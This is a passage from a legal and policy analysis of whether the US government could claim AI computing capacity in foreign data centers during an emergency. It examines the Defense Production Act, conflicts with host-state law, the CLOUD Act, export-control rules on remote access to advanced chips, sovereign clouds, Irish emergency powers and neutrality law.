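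The European governments made a similar case in the European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982). They objected that Washington was forcing European companies to carry out American policy, and noted that Congress had passed laws against foreign governments that tried to use American companies in the same way. They also noted that Reagan had relied on a foreign-policy power rather than a national-security one.

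That last point would help the U.S. government in a real cyberattack. But the European Communities described the protective principle as covering acts that most developed legal systems treat as crimes, so the principle would still support jurisdiction over the attackers better than over a data-center company.

The United States had better statutory support for applying export controls to foreign subsidiaries in 1982 than it would have for an order to a Dublin data center under Title I of the Defense Production Act. *Extraterritorial Application of the Export Administration Act of 1979*, a student note from the period, finds that Congress clearly meant the controls to cover those subsidiaries, but that the justifications under international law are generally unsupportable.

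The politics could be easier than in the old disputes, though. France had recognized Communist China in 1964 and wanted to trade with it, and Western Europe wanted Siberian gas. But Ireland might welcome patches made in Dublin if the same attack were damaging Irish hospitals. The old disputes are therefore a better guide to what happens when a host state disagrees than to how often one will.

### When two governments give opposite orders

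An American company that disobeyed a US government order because Ireland had forbidden the work could plead foreign compulsion in an American court. Under the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a court has discretion to excuse a violation of US law, or reduce the penalty, if another state's law compelled the violation. The company must show that it would probably have faced severe sanctions abroad and that it tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

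The Supreme Court considered good faith in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), in which a Swiss company could not produce bank records for an American lawsuit without breaking Swiss criminal law. The company made serious efforts to get permission. The Court held that a judge should not have dismissed its whole case for failing to produce all the records, because it had been unable to comply rather than unwilling.

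Dresser tried to use the defense in 1982. According to Appleton, the administration replied that the French subsidiary had not shown that it tried to get out of the requisition, and had even encouraged the French government to issue it. No court settled the point. A cloud company that received a US order for Dublin capacity would therefore do better to ask the Irish government openly for permission than to hint that it would like a ban. If Ireland refused, the company could also argue that it had not disobeyed "willfully", which the DPA requires for a criminal conviction.

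The foreign compulsion defense is weaker if engineers in Seattle can do the work. Courts have mostly accepted it for conduct inside the country that compels it, and Irish law has less authority over what an American employee does in the United States. But winning that argument months later would be of little use to the US government, because the defenders would have gone without the machines even if the company eventually paid a fine.

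Host states can create the conflict deliberately by passing a blocking statute, a law that forbids companies to obey certain foreign rules. Britain passed one, the Protection of Trading Interests Act, in 1980 after years of argument over American antitrust law. In August 1982 it used the act to forbid four companies to comply with the pipeline restrictions. One of them, John Brown Engineering of Scotland, then shipped six turbines with American-made rotors.

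The European Union's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, would be much less useful against an emergency order for compute. It forbids European companies from complying with the US laws listed in its annex, which are sanctions laws aimed mainly at Cuba and Iran. The statute binds the Irish subsidiary of a US cloud company, but the annex doesn't include the Defense Production Act.

The European Commission can add a law to the annex, but the European Parliament and the member states normally have two months to object. When the Commission added the renewed US sanctions on Iran in 2018, it adopted the change on June 6, and the change took effect on August 7. With a similar delay, a ten-day compute order would end weeks before the law authorizing it was covered by the annex.

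The statute also does not fully protect customers whose suppliers obey a listed law. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), a German telephone company with large American interests had canceled an Iranian bank's contracts. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bank could rely on the blocking statute in a German court. If the evidence suggested that the company was complying with US sanctions, the company would have to prove that it had another reason for canceling. However, the German court also had to consider whether continuing the contracts would expose the company to disproportionate losses. A cloud company facing heavy American penalties would also argue that its losses would be disproportionate.

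Without relying on the blocking statute, Irish customers could use ordinary contract law to ask an Irish court to stop the operator from taking machines they had paid for. Whether they got an injunction within 72 hours would depend on their contracts, which often give the operator broad rights to suspend service and limit what it owes for an outage.

### The Microsoft warrant and the CLOUD Act

American law treats data abroad differently, and people who think that orders can reach a cloud company's sites anywhere are often thinking of data. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. Its American staff could have retrieved them from the United States,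 using a database program that worked on its servers worldwide.

A district court upheld the warrant in 2014 because Microsoft controlled the emails wherever they were stored. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed in 2016. It applied the presumption against extending federal statutes abroad and decided that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 was mainly about users' privacy. The court held that Microsoft would invade the customer's privacy in Dublin, where it would access the emails, even if the command came from an American office.

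That reasoning weakens the argument that Title I applies in Dublin because the company makes its decisions near Seattle. But its authority is limited. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018 while the case was before the Supreme Court, which then declared the dispute moot and vacated the Second Circuit's judgment. Another court could still find the reasoning persuasive.

The CLOUD Act requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are in the United States or abroad. A provider can ask a court to cancel or change an order if the customer is not American and doesn't live in the United States, and obeying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain signed the first such agreement in 2019. Without an agreement, the provider has to rely on judges'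 general willingness to consider foreign interests.

Congress has explicitly told American cloud companies to obey certain orders about machines in Dublin, but only orders about data. None of the act's three verbs covers stopping a customer's work or lending its chips to someone else, and there are practical reasons to treat those steps differently.

| | Handing over data | Lending capacity |
|---|---|---|
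| What the operator does | Copies files it already holds | Ends customers' jobs and runs new ones |
| Effect on customers | They keep their files and may not notice | They lose machines they are paying for |
| Time needed | Often minutes or hours | Ten days in the patching example |
| Host state's chance to react | May learn of it afterwards | Can intervene while the work is running |

International lawyers were already treating demands for evidence as a mild form of extraterritorial authority in the 1980s. In preparatory work printed in the Institute of International Law's *Yearbook, Vol. 65, Part I* (1993), the Dutch lawyer Maarten Bos ranked the ways a state can extend its authority abroad, from weakest to strongest. He ranked orders to a resident to carry out isolated acts in another country for a limited time as second weakest, and gave court orders to fetch evidence as a leading example.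 Another Dutch expert, Paul Peters, thought an order to a resident company about its own business abroad became extraterritorial only when it directed how a foreign subsidiary should operate.

An order for compute in Dublin would exceed the limit Peters sets, because the Irish subsidiary runs the machines. Ten days of work on 100,000 chips would also be hard to call an isolated act.

Host states sometimes agree to disclosure when they see little at stake. Bos mentions that in February 1985, according to newspaper reports at the time, Switzerland's highest court ordered three banks to give documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission because no vital Swiss interest was involved. A government might be slower to reach that conclusion about a large block of its own companies' computing capacity.

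Richardson and colleagues are also cautious about this. They mostly imagine data-center operators keeping records, checking AI companies' claims about their compute use, and enforcing rules against those companies. Even for these purposes, they expect the United States would probably have to negotiate with host states, as it did after the CLOUD Act.

### What headquarters can change remotely

The technical premise is the strongest of the three, at least for ordinary cloud regions. A cloud company uses management software to decide whose work runs on which machines. With the right permissions, an engineer in Seattle could turn machines in Dublin over to the government roughly as follows:

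1. Stop the software from putting new work on the chosen machines.
2. Warn the tenants, and give their programs time to save their progress.
3. End the programs and erase what they leave in memory and on local disks.
4. Load the defenders' software and their AI model.
5. Open a secure connection for the defenders and shut everyone else out.

Cloud companies routinely do most of this with discounted capacity, which they sell on condition that they can take it back. Amazon gives customers of its Spot service two minutes' warning before reclaiming a machine. An operator could reclaim such machines for the government without breaking a contract, so they would be the obvious first choice. Few may be available, because customers reserve a large part of the best AI chips long in advance.

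Some customers rent whole servers and install their own software on them. The operator can usually restart or wipe those servers, but it can't move the customer's work elsewhere first. If a customer is weeks into training a model and last saved a copy hours ago, the sudden loss could be expensive. In a few places, the American company isn't in charge. Two Chinese companies, Sinnet and NWCD, operate Amazon's cloud regions in mainland China, for example.

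In July 2025, Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the company. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The episode shows that an operator can quickly cut off a customer in another country remotely, and that it may soon reverse the decision if the customer sues there. It doesn't show that an operator could run a third party's work on the same machines for ten days.

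An operator would need some help on site for that long. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected problems interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have about 47 problems a day. If each problem disabled an eight-chip server and Irish technicians refused to repair any, the government would lose about 3,800 chips, or 4 percent of the total, in ten days.

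The technicians' refusal to make repairs would therefore be tolerable, but it would be much worse if they disconnected the building from the network, which might take one person a few minutes. Remote control works without active help from local staff, but it still depends on them not interfering with the machines.

### American ships under foreign flags

The closest precedent for relying on assets in this way is in shipping. After the Second World War, American companies registered many ships in Panama, Liberia and Honduras, where taxes were low and they could hire cheaper crews. A ship is subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies, much as a data center is subject to the law of its host state. US military planners still counted many of these ships as available in a war, calling them under "effective US control". The Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted the idea in 1947.

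The planners' main legal basis was section 902 of the Merchant Marine Act of 1936, which lets the government requisition ships owned by US citizens during a national emergency. But an American oil company's tanker often formally belonged to a Liberian or Panamanian subsidiary, so the planners treated the American shareholders as the owners.

The US government also relied on promises from shipowners. Owners needed its approval to move a ship from the American flag to a foreign one, and it could require them to promise to hand the ship over in an emergency. Other owners signed similar promises voluntarily and could get government war-risk insurance in return. These contracts were probably more useful than the statute, because owners who had agreed in advance could not easily claim that a ship was beyond the government's reach.

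The flag states mostly accepted the arrangement by not objecting to it. Their laws did not stop an American owner from handing a ship over to the US government, which is partly why the planners counted ships under those flags and not under many others. But the United States had no general treaty obliging Liberia or Panama to cooperate in every war. In October 1973 Liberia's president barred ships under its flag from carrying arms to the Arab-Israeli war. The owners' promises to the US government would not have exempted a captain from that order.

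Crews were an even bigger worry. Most were not American, so US law gave the government little power to make them sail into a war zone. The gap became plainer in 1963, when the Supreme Court held in *McCulloch v. Sociedad Nacional* that American labor law did not cover the foreign crews of Honduran-flag ships, even though an American company ultimately owned the ships. Two years later, the crews of a Greek ship and a Mexican ship refused to carry military cargo to Vietnam. Those ships weren't part of the effective-control fleet, but its crews could have refused too.

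American maritime unions stressed this risk, though they also wanted the jobs on those ships for their members. The owners replied that foreign sailors had served on Panamanian ships in the Second World War, and that higher pay would persuade enough of them to do so again. The United States never requisitioned the fleet as a whole, so neither claim was fully tested.

A data center is easier to use than a ship because headquarters can operate it without a willing crew, but harder because it always stays in the host state's territory, whereas a tanker can sail to Houston, where US marshals can board it. The ship contracts are a better model for a compute emergency than the requisition power. Under a similar contract, a cloud company could promise now to supply capacity from named sites abroad, and the host states could raise any objections before anyone needs it.

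### European clouds designed to resist a US parent

Because an American headquarters may be able to direct its company's machines in Europe, some European governments and companies want machines that it can't direct. The cloud industry sells these as sovereign clouds, which vary in how far they separate the machines from the American company.

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. German companies run it, with EU citizens as managing directors and staff who live in the EU. It has its own systems for billing and checking users' identities, and Amazon designed it to keep working if it loses its connection to the rest of the company. An engineer in Seattle should therefore have no login to reassign machines there, although Amazon still owns the German companies.

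Critics say ownership is the deciding factor. The CLOUD Act applies to data within a provider's control, and a court may decide that a parent company controls data held by its wholly owned subsidiary. In a legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry, scholars at the University of Cologne concluded that American authorities could demand that US parent companies hand over data held in Europe. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked the legal director of Microsoft France whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

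German company law also supports the critics' argument. Amazon chose the GmbH, a form of limited company whose shareholders can give the managing directors binding instructions. In an AG, the usual form for large listed companies, the management board runs the business on its own responsibility. If the US government gave Amazon an order, Amazon could therefore instruct its German managers to carry it out and replace any who refused.

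The managers would still have to refuse an instruction that broke German or EU law. If Amazon replaced them, the new managers could be prosecuted under the same law and would need local engineers to carry out the change. A parent company can choose who runs its subsidiary, but that doesn't give it working passwords within 72 hours. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for data than for capacity that the government needs within days, because a US court can keep fining the parent until it hands over the files.

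Two French projects go further by taking ownership away from the American supplier. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud software in its own data centers. The defense company Thales controls S3NS, which does the same with Google's software. Both were designed to meet France's SecNumCloud standard, which caps non-European ownership of a company at 24 percent for any one shareholder and 39 percent in total.

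The American government could order Microsoft to stop sending software updates to Bleu, but Microsoft owns no shares in Bleu, so it cannot instruct Bleu's managers, and it has no routine access to Bleu's machines. Bleu would probably keep running for a while on the software it already had, with a growing risk from unpatched flaws. The order would damage the service without giving the American government any chips for its own work.

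This degree of separation is expensive. Microsoft tried an earlier version in Germany, where a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom acted as trustee and controlled Microsoft's access to customers' data. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and got new features later. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021. As long as most customers keep choosing the ordinary cloud, American engineers will keep access to the machines those customers use.

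## Export licenses as a hold on chips already abroad

A European cloud company with no American parent probably still runs its AI services on American-designed chips. US export law applies to those chips wherever they are, which gives the US government some hold over operators it can't command through an American parent. But export law consists mainly of prohibitions, and a government that wants 100,000 H100-equivalents for patching software needs an operator to provide them.

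### How the law stays attached to a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, is the part of the Commerce Department that decides who may receive controlled chips. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it regulates three kinds of event:

- an export, when a chip leaves the United States
- a reexport, when a chip goes from one foreign country to another
- an in-country transfer, when a chip gets a new user or a new use within the same foreign country.

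A chip can therefore undergo a transfer while it stays bolted into the same rack.

Many Nvidia chips never enter the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and other Asian factories build them into servers. BIS covers these chips through its foreign direct product rules. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that such a rule can apply to a product made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if its makers used US technology, US software or US-designed equipment. The rule for advanced AI chips applies worldwide. A covered chip stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to a guide in the National Law Review (2026).

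BIS requires a license for only some of the chips under its authority, depending on where a chip is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. In 2023 BIS began to require licenses for shipments to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and dozens of other countries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). It also required them for shipments anywhere in the world to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Ireland and Norway were not on the list, so an ordinary European buyer could get the same chips without a license.

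### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them from data centers in countries such as Malaysia. BIS issued a rule to limit this practice, which took effect on November 19, 2026, and is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. The new section 744.24 requires a license to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data center if the supplier knows that the data center gives, or will give, restricted companies more than 12,000,000 units of computing power. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China, Russia or Iran.

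Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 12,000,000 TPP equals just under 758 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the equivalent for newer hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
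|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is low, since four racks would fit in a small room, but it counts only the capacity that restricted companies use. A campus with a million H100s and no such customers therefore needs no license under this section. Data centers in the United States are also outside the rule, because their chips have not been exported.

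BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads, including over ordinary digital connections, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by giving a Chinese customer 400 H100s at each of two linked sites. Suppliers also have to find out how a data center checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data center won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the checks must also cover customers outside the restricted countries that train or provide models for companies inside them.

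The most important change for chips already abroad is that a change in their use can require a license after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), counts it as an in-country transfer if a data center later starts providing significant computing power to restricted companies. The data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then get a license. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and US companies get no exemption.

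Operators that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that it is unclear what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer. BIS made an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's introduction seems to give those operators only 90 days too.

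BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where chips need a license for any use, because it thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on to restricted companies. A recipient with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other officials.

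Commerce introduced easier terms for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. Most shipments there still need a license, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. The country requirement doesn't apply if the recipient and all end users are on a list of preapproved entities. Those entities must still comply with section 744.24, so a preapproved Emirati operator can't freely rent 758 H100s to a Chinese company.

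A court may strike down at least part of the rule if it is challenged. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, since the customer received no hardware, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it clearer power over cloud services. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January, but it hasn't become law. A company could argue that BIS wouldn't have asked for the power if it already had it. BIS could answer that it is regulating a new use of hardware, which existing law covers.

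There is a similar dispute about earlier deployments. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered a data center if a restricted company used more than half of the center's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about those deployments significant but contestable. Operators who relied on the old advice now have to decide whether to report themselves.

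### Whether a power to forbid can become a power to command

If BIS forbade every use of an operator's chips except patching software for the US government, the operator could comply by switching the machines off. Section 744.24 also wouldn't support such an order, because it concerns only service to restricted companies. BIS can notify an individual company that it needs a license for particular items, but under this section only if it is concerned about their use to serve restricted companies.

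The prohibition would be more useful against the attackers. If they were renting chips through a company with a Chinese parent, BIS could tell the data center that it needed a license to continue and then deny the license. That might slow the attack and free some machines, which the operator could rent to the defenders or to anyone else.

A license condition is a better way to create a duty to act, because the buyer accepts it in return for the chips. BIS already attaches duties to export permission, such as reporting and security measures. In a January 2026 rule, it also made exporters of certain chips to China certify that the United States had enough supply and that making the chips wouldn't divert factory capacity from American users (Federal Register, 2026). Export terms therefore already protect American access to newly made chips, but not to machines that are already running.

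A license condition might require an operator to give up 5 percent of its capacity in an emergency, at 24 hours' notice, for at most ten days a year and at the normal commercial price. At a campus with the two million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects for Abu Dhabi, 5 percent would supply all 100,000 needed in the patching example. The operator would lose at most about 0.14 percent of its annual capacity (5 percent × 10/365). The condition could also require the operator to set up secure access for the defenders in advance and test it once a year, which would reduce the technical delay.

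BIS has a reasonable argument that it could impose such a condition. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act to protect national security and foreign policy. It exempted most decisions under the Act from the usual court review of agency action, so a company would have a harder time suing over a license term than over most federal regulations.

The argument against using export licenses this way is that export controls exist to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries. Reserving capacity for the government's own use looks more like procurement, for which Congress wrote the Defense Production Act. Congress also forbids BIS to charge fees for considering license applications, and free computing time would resemble a fee, which is one reason for the government to pay the normal price. WilmerHale suggests that BIS may have needed new legislation to regulate rented capacity at all.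 If so, its authority to claim some of that capacity for the government is even less certain.

The condition also needs a license to go into, and many foreign sites don't have one.

| Site | License for ordinary use? | Where a reservation could go |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin, US-owned operator | No | A contract with the operator |
| Norway, European operator | No | A contract with the operator or the tenant |
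| Malaysia, US-owned operator | No, but the supplier reports monthly | A contract with the operator |
| Malaysia, local operator | Yes | The license |
| Abu Dhabi, preapproved companies only | No | The terms of preapproval |
| Abu Dhabi, other companies | Yes | The license |

A reservation condition would therefore work mainly in the countries Washington trusts less, where defenders might be reluctant to send a list of unpatched flaws. BIS could require licenses in Ireland and Norway too, but it has just rescinded a rule that required them worldwide. The condition would also come too late for most chips already abroad. BIS can revise or revoke a license, but an operator that received its chips last year under a license without a reservation clause could say it never agreed to provide capacity. BIS would have more bargaining power when that operator applied for its next shipment.

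### What the Gulf buyers have promised

No US license or agreement with the Emirates or Saudi Arabia is publicly known to reserve capacity for an American emergency. When the United States and the Emirates announced their AI partnership in May 2025, the Emirati government promised to align its national-security rules more closely with American ones and to prevent others from diverting US technology. It also promised to invest in US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

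In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI, and the Commerce Department approved chip sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. These requirements would help officials learn where the chips are and who has access to them, but a duty to report on the chips doesn't oblige the companies to lend them.

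The full licenses are confidential, so a reservation clause could exist without outsiders knowing. Such a clause seems unlikely, because a Gulf government would probably want something in return for so large a concession, and neither side has mentioned such a trade. The Emirati promise to invest in the United States may do more for emergency supply than any likely license term, since the Defense Production Act clearly applies to data centers there.

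An authorization that BIS created in 2024 came closer to involving the host government. It let preapproved foreign data centers receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure". A similar assurance could have covered emergency use, but the November 2026 rule abolished the authorization.

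### Which sanctions would work within days

Withholding future chips would punish an operator that refuses to help, but it would not affect the machines already running. If the next shipment is due in three months, the emergency will be over before then. The threat could still work immediately if the operator believed it. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, another 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion, while the ten days of capacity in the patching example are worth $48 million. An operator that badly wanted the next shipment would have good reason to give in, much as Allseas did when it stopped work on Nord Stream 2.

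The operator might not believe the threat, though. Washington wants other countries to buy American chips, and cutting off a large customer would encourage the rest to look for Chinese alternatives. The operator may also fear its own government more than it fears Washington.

BIS can act faster with a temporary denial order, which bars a company from dealing in US-controlled goods and technology, initially for up to 180 days. Commerce obtained such an order against Dresser France on the day the compressors sailed. But under current rules BIS has to show that the order is needed to prevent an imminent violation, and refusing to lend computers isn't a violation unless a license condition or some other law requires the loan. An emergency clause in the license would make refusal a violation, which could give BIS grounds for an order even if nobody expected it to seize anything.

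Even then, an order might do little damage in ten days. It could stop Nvidia from supplying spare parts and technical help, but at Meta's failure rate, a site without repairs would lose only about 4 percent of its chips in that time. Sanctions on the operator's access to dollars would hurt more, because the operator has to pay suppliers and collect rent from foreign customers. Sanctions could also stop it from accepting the US government's payment for the capacity.

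Disabling the chips remotely would be quick if they had a mechanism for it, but Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch. If future chips had one, officials could use it to punish an operator or keep a stolen machine from working, but they couldn't use a chip they had turned off to write patches.

### Keeping chips at home

Another approach is to limit how much compute companies put abroad. The Biden administration tried this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips almost worldwide. Companies with a new universal authorization could build in many countries without separate permission. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that these companies had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.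 They could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group, and those with headquarters in the United States also had to keep at least half there.

An American company with a million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States and could have put no more than 70,000 in the Emirates. The rule was meant to control the spread of AI, but it would also have kept a large share of each company's capacity within reach of an ordinary priority order. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, so no such limits now apply.

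On November 20, 2026, a day after the new export rule took effect, President Trump publicly opposed US companies building abroad. His statement doesn't itself change any company's legal duties, but BIS could act on it by ending the exemption for US-owned recipients in the five added countries or by requiring licenses in more places. On December 1, Holland & Knight still described that exemption as part of the rule, so companies with an American parent kept their advantage when building in Malaysia.

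Turning the statement into policy would help in an emergency if the companies built the same data centers in Texas instead. Power shortages and local opposition could prevent that, and foreign customers would still want capacity near them. Foreign companies might then build the sites abroad with the same Nvidia chips, and the US government would have no American parent company to command. It would have to rely on the terms of its export licenses, and in most of Europe there would be no license.

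### The objection from international law

When a Malaysian company rents chips to a Chinese customer in Johor, its only connection with the United States is that an American company designed the chips. During the 1982 pipeline dispute, the European Communities argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that international law doesn't let a state use them to claim authority over whoever controls them abroad. The new rule is open to the same objection, and it also covers services the company provides long after it has paid for the hardware.

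The first American reply is that buyers consent, because they accept advanced chips subject to US law. When suppliers ship without a license, the new rule requires them to warn recipients in writing about later changes of use. The United States could also invoke the protective principle on security grounds. In the Federal Register text, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that restricted companies could use rented computing power to support weapons development and cyberattacks.

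The consent argument is good against the original buyer but weaker against a later owner that never dealt with an American supplier. It also doesn't show that Malaysia agreed to let another government regulate a business on its territory. The security argument is stronger for keeping chips away from a hostile army than for punishing a Norwegian operator that declines to displace its customers.

The objection would largely disappear if the host government agreed in advance. If the Emirates signed an agreement letting Washington claim 5 percent of a campus's computing capacity for ten days, an operator there could follow the American order without defying its own government. The two governments would still have to settle who decides that an emergency has begun, and whether the Emirates could take the machines back if the attack that prompted the order also reached Abu Dhabi.

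## What host governments can order, refuse or fail to protect

Without an advance agreement, the host government can answer an American order in several ways, and most of them are faster than a lawsuit.

| Host's step | Likely time | Effect on the American work | What the host gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct local staff | Hours | Technicians stop repairs or disconnect machines | Little, unless they have administrative access |
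| Cut the network links | Minutes to hours | Nobody abroad can control the machines or collect results | Nothing |
| Cut the power | Minutes to days | Everything stops once the backup generators do | Nothing |
| Enter the site | Hours | Police can halt the work and seize equipment | Evidence and idle machines |
| Requisition the site | Days or weeks | The host becomes the lawful user | The capacity, if someone can log in |
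| Consent | Hours to weeks | The work can go ahead | Whatever it negotiates, such as early access to patches |

Cutting a data center's power requires access to the site, because diesel generators take over when the grid supply fails. Emergency crews in the United Arab Emirates switched off both the power and the generators at an Amazon data center in March 2026, after objects struck it and started a fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. But cutting power to a data center in Dublin would also affect every European business in the building, so the Irish government would probably start with an order to the local staff.

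A host government can shut down a data center much more easily than it can use one. If Ireland requisitioned a data center in Dublin, the operator's engineers in Seattle could lock the administrative accounts before Irish officials arrived. The officials could wipe the servers and install their own software, but that might take weeks on 100,000 chips. Neither the host government nor the operator's home government can easily use the capacity alone, because each can block the other.

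The host government's consent ends the dispute between the two states, but it doesn't automatically release the data center operator from its contracts. If an Irish minister approved emergency US use of a data center in Ireland, displaced customers could still sue the operator unless a law prevented it or they agreed not to.

### Ireland's emergency powers

The Irish Constitution protects private property but lets the state limit property rights for the common good. Its strongest emergency provision, Article 28.3.3°, shields a law from almost any constitutional challenge if parliament passes it to secure public safety and preserve the state in time of war or armed rebellion. A "time of war" can include a war in which Ireland isn't fighting, if both houses of parliament resolve that the war has created a national emergency.

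Parliament did this in September 1939 and also passed an Emergency Powers Act that let ministers control essential supplies and take property by order. The Act expired in 1946, but Ireland formally remained under successive states of emergency until 1995.

Article 28.3.3° does not by itself give ministers power over a data center. Parliament would have to pass a new Act, and the article would not protect that Act from constitutional challenge if the attackers were criminals and there was no armed conflict. In that case, the Act would have to meet the ordinary requirements for limiting property rights by serving a public purpose, using proportionate means and usually providing compensation. Ten days' paid use of a data center during an attack on hospitals could probably meet those requirements.

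Ireland's parliament can also act quickly. On the night of February 6, 2013, the government introduced a bill to liquidate a state-owned bank, and the president signed it the next morning. A bill about data centers could in theory become law well within 72 hours.

The government might prefer to negotiate rather than issue an order. In spring 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Ireland's private hospitals agreed to make about 2,000 beds available to the public health service for three months. The deal claimed capacity at short notice and displaced paying customers, as a compute order would. The state also paid for many beds it never used, a risk for any government that reserves capacity before it knows how much it needs.

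Irish ministers have few obvious ways to block an American order under existing law. Since January 2025, Ireland has been able to review and prohibit deals that give investors from most countries outside the EU control of sensitive assets, including data-processing infrastructure. But a ten-day rental may not amount to control, and a parent company's instruction to its subsidiary isn't a purchase. The government might need a new law to refuse the order, as well as to requisition compute itself.

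Ireland's government might not want to refuse. In May 2021, criminals used ransomware to cripple the computers of the country's health service, and staff took months to restore them all. Ministers who remember that attack may want the patches as much as the US government does.

### What neutrality allows on commercial machines

Ireland calls its policy military neutrality, by which it mainly means staying out of military alliances. The international law of neutrality is more demanding, but it applies only to armed conflicts between states. It would not apply to a criminal gang's attack on American hospitals, but it would matter if the United States were at war with another country and wanted the Dublin chips for work connected with the fighting.

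The main text on neutrality is the fifth Hague Convention of 1907, much of which now counts as customary law and so binds states that never joined it. A state at war may not move troops or military supplies across neutral territory, or set up a radio station there to communicate with its forces, and the neutral state must not allow it to. But under Article 8, the neutral state doesn't have to stop a state at war from using private companies' telegraph and telephone cables or radio equipment. If the neutral state does restrict their use, Article 9 requires it to treat both sides alike.

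A data center that rents chips to anyone who pays is much like a private telephone company in 1907. On this reading, Ireland could let the operator serve the US government as long as it would also let it serve the United States' enemy. This equal treatment is somewhat theoretical, because export controls and sanctions would usually stop the enemy from renting the chips anyway.

But a telephone cable only carries messages, whereas a data center can produce something new, such as a patch or a working attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations by experts whom a NATO-accredited center brought together, concludes that a neutral state may not knowingly allow belligerents to conduct hostile cyber operations from infrastructure on its territory. The purpose of the work therefore matters more than who owns the chips:

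- Patching hospital software for an American health agency is close to ordinary commerce, even in wartime.
- Patching the software of an air-defense system directly helps one side's forces, so Ireland would have a harder time calling it neutral trade.
- Breaking into the enemy's networks from Dublin would oblige Ireland to intervene once it knew.

Defenders could move down this list unintentionally, because a program they write to test a flaw could also work against the enemy's systems. Before agreeing to the work, an Irish official would probably want written limits on it and a way to check that they are followed.

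An Irish court considered the law of neutrality during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American troops were passing through Shannon Airport. Edward Horgan, a retired army officer, argued that the government had abandoned neutrality. In *Horgan v. An Taoiseach*, the High Court accepted that customary law forbids a neutral state from letting large numbers of a belligerent's troops cross its territory on the way to war. It still refused to intervene, because the rule gave Horgan no rights he could enforce against the government, and because the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, had approved the arrangement.

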